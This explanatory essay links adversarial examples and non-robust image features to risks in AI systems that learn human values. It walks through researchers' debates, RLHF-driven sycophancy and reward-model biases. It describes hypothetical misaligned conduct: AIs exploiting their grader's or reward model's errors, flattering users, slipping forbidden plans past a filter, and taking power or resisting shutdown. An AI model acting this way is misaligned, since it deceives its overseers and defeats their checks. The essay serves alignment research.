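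Buckner's scientific example is protein folding. In the first prediction competition it entered, AlphaFold beat the best existing analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Other research suggested that networks may succeed at such tasks by detecting "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole protein chain. Buckner speculates that these resemble the non-robust features of images. The example shows how science might benefit from patterns people find hard to grasp, but it isn't evidence that the fingerprints are non-robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

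A science built on such patterns might never give people a feeling of understanding. Buckner replies that explanations have other virtues, including precision, factual accuracy and a good fit with background theory, which could partly make up for this.

Buckner (2021), in *Comparative Bias in the Science of Machine Behaviour*, applies a similar argument to maximizing inputs. Activation maximization on Google's Inception network produced chimeras such as "pig-snails" and "camel-birds", which people took as a sign that its processing was alien. But when other researchers applied the same kind of search to neurons in a live monkey, they got similarly strange images. We have no reason to think people could picture what would most excite a neuron in their own visual cortex.

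This weakens the argument that a strange image is evidence of an alien concept, at least for single units. It is less relevant to a classifier's "cat" output, which corresponds better to a person's overall judgment than to one neuron. The fair comparison would be with the image that a person finds most cat-like of all possible images, but no one can run that search on a human brain.

Later philosophical work is compatible with Buckner's claim. Freiesleben (2023) examined the common belief that networks must develop human concepts to perform complex tasks. He concluded that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, but that the evidence is against individual units storing them. If he is right about individual units, an image that maximizes one unit may not show a concept of either kind.

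Boge (2023), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, proposes that parts of a network can function as concepts do in human reasoning without being concepts. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The usual worry is that a network, like Hans, succeeds by using an irrelevant cue. Boge worries instead that a network may succeed by tracking something relevant that researchers cannot recognize, so that science advances without anyone understanding why.

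### Whiskers, noses and dataset traces

Buckner treats "non-robust" as nearly the same as "incomprehensible to humans", but the formal definition concerns only how easily a small change can flip a feature. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguished three types of feature and proposed that many non-robust features respond to parts of things people recognize.

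- Type A features are robust and respond to patterns people can interpret, such as the shape of a whole dog.
- Type B features are non-robust and respond to small, highly predictive pieces of those patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A piece may look meaningless by itself, but it is *entangled* with the larger pattern, so the two occur together.
- Type C features are non-robust and respond to predictive traces in the dataset that are independent of the robust features. The compression trace would be an example.

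To test whether networks learn Type B features, Springer and colleagues trained classifiers on the random-label and permuted-label datasets described earlier, so that the classifiers would rely on non-robust features. They then tested the classifiers on test images rebuilt with a robust network, using the method that produced the robust dataset. In principle, only features that the robust network uses should predict the label in these images. A classifier that had learned only dataset traces should do no better than guessing, but one that had learned the texture of noses might recognize some noses.

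The table shows the accuracy of these classifiers. The L2 budgets are those used to train the robust networks that guided the rebuilding. Uniform guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on the nine ImageNet classes.

| Data and training labels | Original test photographs | Rebuilt, budget 1/16 | Rebuilt, budget 1/4 | Rebuilt, budget 1/2 | Rebuilt, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
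| CIFAR-10, permuted | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet, random | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, permuted | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

The scores with random labels are clearly above guessing, but leakage of visible features could explain part of them. The permuted-label scores, which avoid this problem, exceed guessing by only 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet margin is larger, but some of it could come from the dataset's large share of dogs, if the test set kept that imbalance.

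The rebuilt images may also contain non-robust features, since networks trained on such images still relied on shared fragile patterns. Some of those patterns could be independent of anything people see. The experiment therefore gives modest support for Type B features but does not show how common they are compared with Type C.

Springer and colleagues also studied what different networks share. They tested a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, trained on correctly labeled photographs, on several sets of images, each rebuilt using a different network. The classifier scored 58.3% on images rebuilt using another standard network, 79.9% using a slightly robust network (budget 1/16), and 56.3% using a much more robust one (budget 1). Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label also transferred far better from a slightly robust network than from a standard one.

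Many small details may stand for the same larger pattern. One network might rely on a dog's nose and another on its fur, and both would be using real parts of dogs. If so, an attack on one network can fail on another even though it changes a pattern that truly predicts the label, so failure to transfer is weaker evidence of a fault than it first appears.

### Telling the three readings apart

The distinction between Types B and C affects how we interpret the static in a maximizing input. If the static exaggerates the texture of whiskers, it fits the alien-concept reading, although the pattern may be less alien than the picture looks. If it exaggerates a compression trace, it fits the wrong-concept reading, because the model's "cat" category then includes heavily compressed pictures of anything. The permuted-label experiment cannot distinguish these readings, because both patterns predict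 labels on the original data and a new network can learn either from mislabeled images. To tell them apart, we need data from a source without the same trace.

Robust training can also help if we measure accuracy on more than one source. In the two-feature example, it lowers accuracy on the original photographs from 98.7% to 85.5%, whatever the fine feature is. On the new collection, accuracy falls by the same amount if that feature is the animals' texture, but rises from 53.9% to 84.1% if it is the compression trace. Removing the weight on the always-black pixel would not change accuracy on either collection, as long as the pixel stays black.

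The table shows how five tests apply to the pattern in a "cat" classifier's maximizing input. Its entries for the wrong-concept reading are based on the assumption that the model learned a misleading pattern from its data.

| Test | Wrong-concept reading | Alien-concept reading | Artifact reading | Where readings agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer: does the pattern raise the "cat" score in other models? | Yes, if their data contain the same misleading pattern | Yes, if they learned the same pattern | No, unless the models share a fault | Wrong and alien; all three if models share a fault |
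| Learnability: can a new model learn from the pattern and then label real photographs? | Yes, for photographs from the same source | Yes | No | Wrong and alien |
| Other sources: does the pattern still predict the label there? | No, or much less well | Yes | No, and it does not predict the label on the original source either | Wrong and artifact, unless we compare both sources |
| Changed search: does the pattern persist? | Yes, unless an image prior hides it | Yes, unless an image prior hides it | No, if the search caused it; possibly, if unconstrained model behavior did | Wrong and alien; sometimes all three |
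| Robust training: what changes? | A fragile pattern fades, which lowers accuracy only where it was predictive; a visible one, such as blue sky, can remain | A fragile pattern fades, which lowers accuracy on all sources | Unconstrained behavior fades without lowering accuracy; patterns caused by the search remain | All three can predict that the static fades |

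## What does each reading imply for an AI that learns human values?

An AI that learns values from human data has a learned score for "good", just as a classifier has one for "cat". Kokotajlo's question about the most cat-like image becomes the question of which outcome the AI scores highest. The tests in the previous section can help identify the pattern behind a strange maximizing input, but how dangerous that pattern is also depends on how the AI uses its score.

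In the two-feature example, suppose the coarse feature measures how well people's lives are going, and the fine feature is a faint pattern that has accompanied good outcomes so far. A model with the best weights, 1 and 40, distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones 98.7% of the time. But its highest-scoring outcome of length 1 is (0.025, 1.0), where people's lives are going neither well nor badly. An AI that steered the world to that outcome would give up almost everything people care about, even though the outcome's score is eight times that of a typical good one.

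### Would richer data give an AI human concepts?

On the alien-concept reading, the fine feature is a real pattern, and the model is right about nearly all outcomes like those in its training data. In the comments on Grace's 2019 post, the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and John Wentworth debated whether better data would solve the remaining problem.

Grace doubted that even a small distance between a description of the good and the real thing would be disastrous. Wentworth answered that we don't know how to measure this distance. Two outcomes that seem almost the same to people may be far apart in a network's representation, or the reverse. An error that is small by the human measure may do little harm, but under many mathematically simple measures, a small error can do great harm.

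He later sketched a mathematical version. Take the best possible state of the world and move a distance d_i away from it in each direction i. The value lost is about

½ · (sum over i of λ_i · d_i²)

where λ_i measures how sharply value falls off in that direction. A move of 0.1 costs 0.005 if λ is 1, but 5 if λ is 1,000. Two AIs can therefore be equally far from the right answer by a simple measure and do very different amounts of damage. Wentworth said this toy model has many problems, but it shows why calling an error "small" tells us little unless we know its direction.

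Shah replied that machine learning seems very good at learning suitable measures of distance. Simple rules for vision or speech would be fragile too, yet trained networks handle both tasks well. He blamed adversarial examples on image datasets, which he thought were too poor to teach the concepts people want, so networks learn concepts that are predictive but not about things we care about. Richer data would include more images in more conditions, as well as touch and perhaps sound, and would let the network act on the world and see what happened. Shah expected a network trained this way to have roughly the human concept of a tree, although it might not have the concept of a Christmas tree.

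Image datasets are small compared with human visual experience. A comment under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* estimates that a person who saw 60 frames a second for 12 hours a day would see almost 9.5 billion frames in ten years. The usual ImageNet training set has 1.2 million photographs.

Larger models have also become more like people in at least one respect, their preference for shape over texture. Another comment cites a very large image network that favored shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. But Feather and colleagues found that neither larger training sets nor training that favors shape made metamers from a network's last layers recognizable to people. None of these networks could touch or move anything, so the results don't directly test Shah's prediction.

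Wentworth thought predictive success was irrelevant, because a network could become excellent at predicting motion or hidden pixels without sharing our sense of which things are alike. For safety, he wanted whatever people consider similar to be similar to the network, and vice versa. Adversarial examples and metamers support him on this point, since they show that accurate networks can lack agreement with people in either direction.

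He also asked how anyone could verify that the concepts match. Shah answered that he was predicting what would happen and did not claim that we could verify it. Wentworth compared this to designing the world's largest bridge by extrapolating from smaller ones, and said a responsible engineer would run simulations first, even if the bridge would stand. Another commenter objected that verification is only a means, since a safe AI is safe whether or not anyone has checked.

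The objection is correct, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to switch the AI on. Existing tests can reveal a mismatch but can't rule one out, because each search covers only some of the possible inputs. So we lack the kind of verification Wentworth wanted, even for trees.

He eventually agreed that richer data would probably produce a human-like concept of a tree, but he did not expect the same for values. Trees form clusters in the physical world that are useful for prediction, but we could predict the world without attributing values or agency to anything in it. Values also concern situations that will never occur, and people agree about values far less than about trees. Shah did not claim that his richer dataset would teach an AI what we value.

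The argument about prediction is weaker for a model trained on human writing. People's values strongly affect what they write, so representing those values helps a model predict text. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argued in a 2025 essay that current AIs have to understand concepts such as "honesty" and "helpfulness" early in training. He added that an AI can understand such a concept without being motivated by it.

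The argument about situations that never occur is harder to answer, because no record of human choices tests how a model rates a world unlike any people have experienced. Shah partly agreed. He thought things would be reasonably likely to go badly, though he wasn't sure, if developers froze a learned representation of human values and then made the AI much more capable. But he expected the AI to keep learning. In the two-feature example, one human judgment on the outcome (0.025, 1.0) would expose the mistake, if someone asked for it before the AI acted.

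Shah also said he did not want an AI that guesses human values and optimizes for them. He preferred one that tries to help, as a personal assistant can without knowing everything the employer values. Wentworth replied that such an AI would still need concepts of wanting and agency, which are no easier to specify than human values.

### Can training remove the wrong concepts?

On the wrong-concept reading, the AI's idea of "good" covers different things from ours, so it can make mistakes even without an extreme search. Yudkowsky predicted errors of this kind from machine learning in a 2018 comment quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. He expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learned. These would be special inputs that look typical by the standards of the training data but break the labeling people intended.

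He did not think more computing power alone would remove them. He also did not expect anyone to develop a competitive training method that left no squiggles for a powerful intelligence to find, at least not before people tried to build human-level AI with machine learning.

Yudkowsky was responding to a summary of the research plans of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano replied that a network probably needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to classify all perturbed images correctly than to classify most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work given enough capacity and data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

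Bartoldson and colleagues later found that robustness on CIFAR-10 improves with scale, which fits Christiano's expectation in one respect. But matching people would take an impractical amount of computation even on that small task. Their measurements also cover only small changes to each pixel, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about anything a powerful intelligence could find.

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack Davis leaned toward Christiano's view. He cited a robust digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained. An L2 attack did not seriously lower its accuracy until the allowed perturbation reached about 4, and by then the changes made sense to people, such as deleting part of a 9's loop to turn it into a 7 or a 4. Researchers had also found that attacks on robust networks can change what people see. Davis took these results to suggest that better and perhaps more resource-intensive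 methods could remove the squiggles.

He called his own eyes "inexpert" and noted that such classifiers were still vulnerable to other kinds of attack. His evidence also comes from changes to existing pictures, so we can infer less from it about maximizing inputs.

A comment under his essay gives a reason adversarial training may not work for values as it does for images. The method requires a rule for what an attacker may do and a correct label for each attacked input. With images, researchers assume that a picture keeps its original label if the attacker stays within the allowed amount of change. An AI that reshapes the world can make large changes, so we can't simply copy the label from a familiar case.

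The two-feature example shows why a larger budget would not help. The maximizing input (0.025, 1.0) is about 1.33 from the center of class +1, while the point halfway between the classes is about 1.0 from either center. If every input within 1.33 of a class center had to keep that class's label, the halfway point would need both labels.

People could instead judge extreme cases directly. The comment describes this as slow and costly, and as risky because human judgment may have adversarial examples of its own. Robust training may not need a correct label for every extreme case, since it has changed how networks respond to inputs far outside its perturbation budget. But researchers cannot yet explain that effect, and we don't know whether it would extend to judgments about values.

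### How arbitrary are a network's errors?

The dispute about squiggles continued after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. An article making a similar case used drawings of shapes to argue that a great many different AIs could pass the same training tests, and that most would not be what their programmers intended.

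In a 2026 comment, Davis objected that the number of possible AIs matters little if training strongly favors some over others. He used the work of Ilyas and colleagues as an example. Many adversarial examples look like arbitrary mistakes, even though the network followed the data more closely than its designers understood.

Davis also cited research that found paths between separately trained networks along which the loss stays low, and research in which models trained on different data learned representations similar enough for one model to use another's. He took these findings as evidence that training is regular enough for people to study its results in advance. He did not conclude that alignment is easy, and he expected the risk from misspecified rewards to grow as AIs learned more from reinforcement and less from human-written data.

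His opponent replied that designers who cannot see all the regularities in their data still cannot foresee what the AI will learn. For example, if networks reliably learn a compression artifact instead of the animal, they learn the wrong concept every time. But regular errors are less dangerous than arbitrary ones, because developers can find them in one model and look for them in the next.

The image experiments support Davis's view for ordinary photographs and common attack budgets, where separately trained networks respond to many of the same patterns. They support it less for unusual inputs, since Nakkiran's specially designed attacks and most metamers worked on only one network. Differences between training runs may therefore matter most on inputs that an AI would reach only through deliberate search.

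### Does the danger disappear if the static is an artifact?

If the static came from the search method, or from the model's behavior on inputs where the training data didn't constrain it, the model may still have a good concept of a cat. We can then use a different search method or give the model only photographs. But an AI that searches for the best outcome itself reaches inputs where the data didn't constrain what it learned.

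The earlier score x₁ + 10x₄ matches the coarse feature on all the data because the pixel x₄ is always black there. The highest-scoring input of length 1 has a coarse value of about 0.10 and a pixel value of 0.995. An AI maximizing this score would put nearly all its effort into the pixel, which never affected the score in the data.

The search method still matters. Some of the static in maximizing images comes from adjusting individual pixels by their gradients, and an AI that plans by choosing among familiar actions would not search that way. But searches that don't use gradients can also produce nonsensical inputs, as Nguyen and colleagues showed with evolutionary algorithms.

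Grace's example of generated faces, which have all the right parts, suggests that learned models don't have to go wrong in this way. Soares replied that he would be impressed when the image that got the highest possible face score from a model looked human.

A face generator produces new samples that resemble its training data, whereas a search for the most face-like image looks for an extreme. Comments under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* discuss when sampling becomes optimization. Suppose someone pressing buttons at random in a video game has less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of beating the first boss. We train a model on a million random games, then ask it for a game with a score that requires beating the boss. In theory, sampling under this condition is equivalent to optimization, but none of the training games show what happens after the boss. A reply adds that such rare games have almost no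 effect on the loss, so even a perfectly trained model may be wrong about them.

The training objective also matters. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI gave subjective ratings of the risk that an AI would exploit another model used to train or check it. It rated the risk as high when the AI is trained to score highly on a learned reward model, because training then rewards the AI for exploiting that model's errors. It rated the risk as low to medium when the AI is trained to imitate human examples, but an AI trained this way also tends to level off at about human performance.

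FAR.AI doubted that greater ability would eliminate these errors. Its researchers had trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo. So under the artifact reading, we have more reason to trust a model's judgment on ordinary cases, but still no reason to trust its judgment on the case it scores highest.

### When people approve of the wrong answers

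Language models provide a more direct example of value learning. Developers ask people to choose the better answer in each pair, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to earn high rewards. A feature of an answer can predict people's choices even if it isn't what they want from an answer.

*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government project for collecting such choices, warns that people may prefer longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers even when the information is about equally good. Some users may also vote without reading both answers carefully. Many of these biases reflect ordinary human judgment rather than labeling mistakes, so they are hard to remove during data collection. A reward model that favors long answers may therefore have learned a real regularity in human choices.

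Flattery works in a similar way. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Optimizing a language model for predicted preferences sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

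We can use an invented example to calculate how optimization turns a mild bias into a serious one. Each answer has a quality q and a level of flattery f. Among the original model's answers, q and f are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model has learned the score r = q + 0.5f.

A common training method maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the original. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With optimization strength s = 1/β, the average quality rises to s and the average flattery to 0.5s.

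Suppose that on reflection people value an answer at q − f², so a little flattery costs almost nothing but a lot is very bad. Compared with the original model, the average value of an answer changes by

s − 0.25s²

Moderate optimization improves the answers. The gain peaks at 1 when s = 2 and falls to 0 by s = 4. At s = 8, the average answer is worse than the original by 8, although the average reward has risen from 0 to 10. The reward model stayed the same throughout, and its small weight on flattery did little harm until the optimization became strong.

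*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this problem for agreement with false statements and derives conditions under which a bias in people's choices produces a reward that favors agreement over correctness. It also proposes a correction that stays as close as possible to the standard solution while preventing the trained model from agreeing with users more than the original model did. In the invented example, the equivalent correction would hold average flattery at 0 and let quality rise to s, so stronger optimization would keep improving the answers.

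But preference training does not always increase flattery. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, emphasizes that whether flattery rises or falls depends on the bias in the comparisons. If people had rated flattering answers lower, the same training would have made those answers rarer.

Reward models can also be more biased than the people they learn from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) added features such as jargon to answers, then compared reward models' preferences with people's. The models favored vagueness and jargon more than people did, and the mismatch was greatest for these two features, at more than 50%. It was also substantial for length and flattery. The models' preference for structured formatting was closest to people's, with a mismatch of about 15%. The tests of structure, jargon and length used only 100 questions, and they measured which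 answers the models preferred, not what a language model optimized for those preferences would write.

These cases are closest to the wrong-concept reading, because the reward model's learned concept of a good answer includes features that people, on reflection, don't consider good. Unlike static, long or flattering answers are easy for people to recognize, like the blue sky that one robust classifier associated with horses. People can therefore test for these features. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends changing the user's stated opinion while keeping the facts the same, and measuring agreement separately from correctness. This shows whether a model has learned to follow the opinion instead of the facts.

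### An agent that does not maximize its score

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that an AI does not need to search for the input that most strongly activates its own concept of good. He described two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One child cares only about how highly she would rate his plans. As he becomes more intelligent, he discovers that her crush on the gym teacher affects her ratings. Eventually he finds a strange sequence of scribbles that she would rate 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

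The other child values working hard. He may make mistakes, but he has no reason to look for scribbles that would fool anyone, including himself. The scribbles play the same role as a maximizing input. Like this child, a person who likes cats does not spend the day looking for the pattern that would most strongly activate their visual system's response to cats. Turner concluded that we should not build AIs whose goal is a high rating from a "grader", meaning anything that evaluates plans, because they would search for the grader's errors.

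A wider search also makes us overestimate the chosen plan by more. If every plan is equally good but our estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors, the best-looking of three plans will seem, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations better than it is, and the best-looking of a million about 4.9. Turner accepts that this "optimizer's curse" affects everyone who compares options, but he thinks it is mild in ordinary decisions. An AI that is trying to make diamonds and can think about its own reasoning would also avoid plans likely to deceive it, since being deceived would not produce more diamonds.

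Critics replied that instilling exactly the right value may be as unrealistic as building a perfect grader. They argued that a capable AI's plans result from strong selection, whatever happens inside it, and that we need some reason to expect this selection to favor good outcomes. Turner answered that values can be imperfect and still work. For example, two people with slightly different ideas of candy may both reliably seek it out.

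His argument is strongest against the danger in the artifact reading, where the AI would exploit errors that it could recognize as errors. It helps less if the AI has the wrong concept. An AI that sincerely values the fine feature would not regard (0.025, 1.0) as a trick, so thinking carefully about its own reasoning would not stop it from choosing that point.

Turner's criticism applies to AIs whose goal is high ratings, not to using a grader during training. But preference training also searches for high rewards, and it can teach a language model to flatter even if the finished model's reasoning never involves its reward.

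### Honesty and "schmonesty"

Carlsmith accepts that AIs may well have alien concepts, and that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would leave a world with almost no value to people. But he thinks we can avoid building AIs that need perfect goals. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and reject options such as resisting shutdown or taking power. Such an AI can have alien concepts as long as they give the right answers in the situations it meets.

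He imagines two AIs that behave honestly in training. One is motivated by the human concept of honesty, and the other by "schmonesty", which differs from honesty in some unusual cases. The second AI may still be safe, because the two concepts may also agree in the new situations that matter. People's concepts of honesty differ slightly too, yet we often trust someone to be honest in circumstances we have never discussed.

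Carlsmith compares this with the difference between classifying new cat photographs and creating the most cat-like image possible. He expects classification to require less similarity to the human concept, because nothing is pushing the concept to its extreme. An honest person rejects dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action possible. Even if an AI did look for the maximally "schmonest" action, that action might be strange without involving a takeover, because power is useful for many long-term goals but usually doesn't make a single action more honest.

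He also considers how to find the image that a current model scores as most cat-like. Prompting an image generator for one gives reasonable pictures, but he leans toward a gradient search as the better test, because the generator's picture may not be the highest-scoring one, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them. He is unsure how human-like the results would seem if we could run the same search on people.

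The comparison with classification works only if the rest of the AI does not try to get around its filter. In the two-feature example, shifts of 0.2 can turn a filter that is nearly always right into one that is nearly always wrong. An AI with a difficult goal has a reason to get useful but forbidden plans past the filter. Carlsmith recognizes this problem and gives the example of an AI that is unwilling to lie but finds a way to take over without lying.

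Carlsmith's evidence from image classifiers shows only that an alien concept does not by itself make failure certain, since classifiers are often reliable on new photographs despite their alien features. But new photographs are not attempts to exploit the classifier, and a mistake by a powerful AI could do far more harm. Carlsmith says that AIs that could destroy the world need to be much more reliable, and that alien concepts make their behavior harder to predict. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superhuman AIs with alien motivations, and he wants researchers to try very hard to avoid this.

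### Can people inspect what the AI has learned?

Developers could rely less on an AI's behavior if they could look inside it and recognize the concepts it uses. Stephen Casper, who studies how to interpret neural networks, argued in 2023 that useful non-robust features may prevent this. If a network relies on patterns that people cannot perceive, people may never fully understand it in intuitive terms, though he thought a complete explanation might still be possible in other terms. He also saw these features as a reason to put more effort into making networks robust and easier to interpret from the start.

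Casper's inference goes beyond the evidence in one respect, because a fragile pattern may be something ordinary, such as the texture of whiskers. His evidence also comes mostly from image classifiers and doesn't show how often a model of human preferences would rely on something people cannot recognize.

If a reward model did rely on such a pattern, correcting it would be much harder than correcting flattery. Developers can hold flattery constant because they can recognize and measure it. If they couldn't recognize the pattern, they might still learn from new data or people's complaints that something was wrong, but they wouldn't know what to hold constant.
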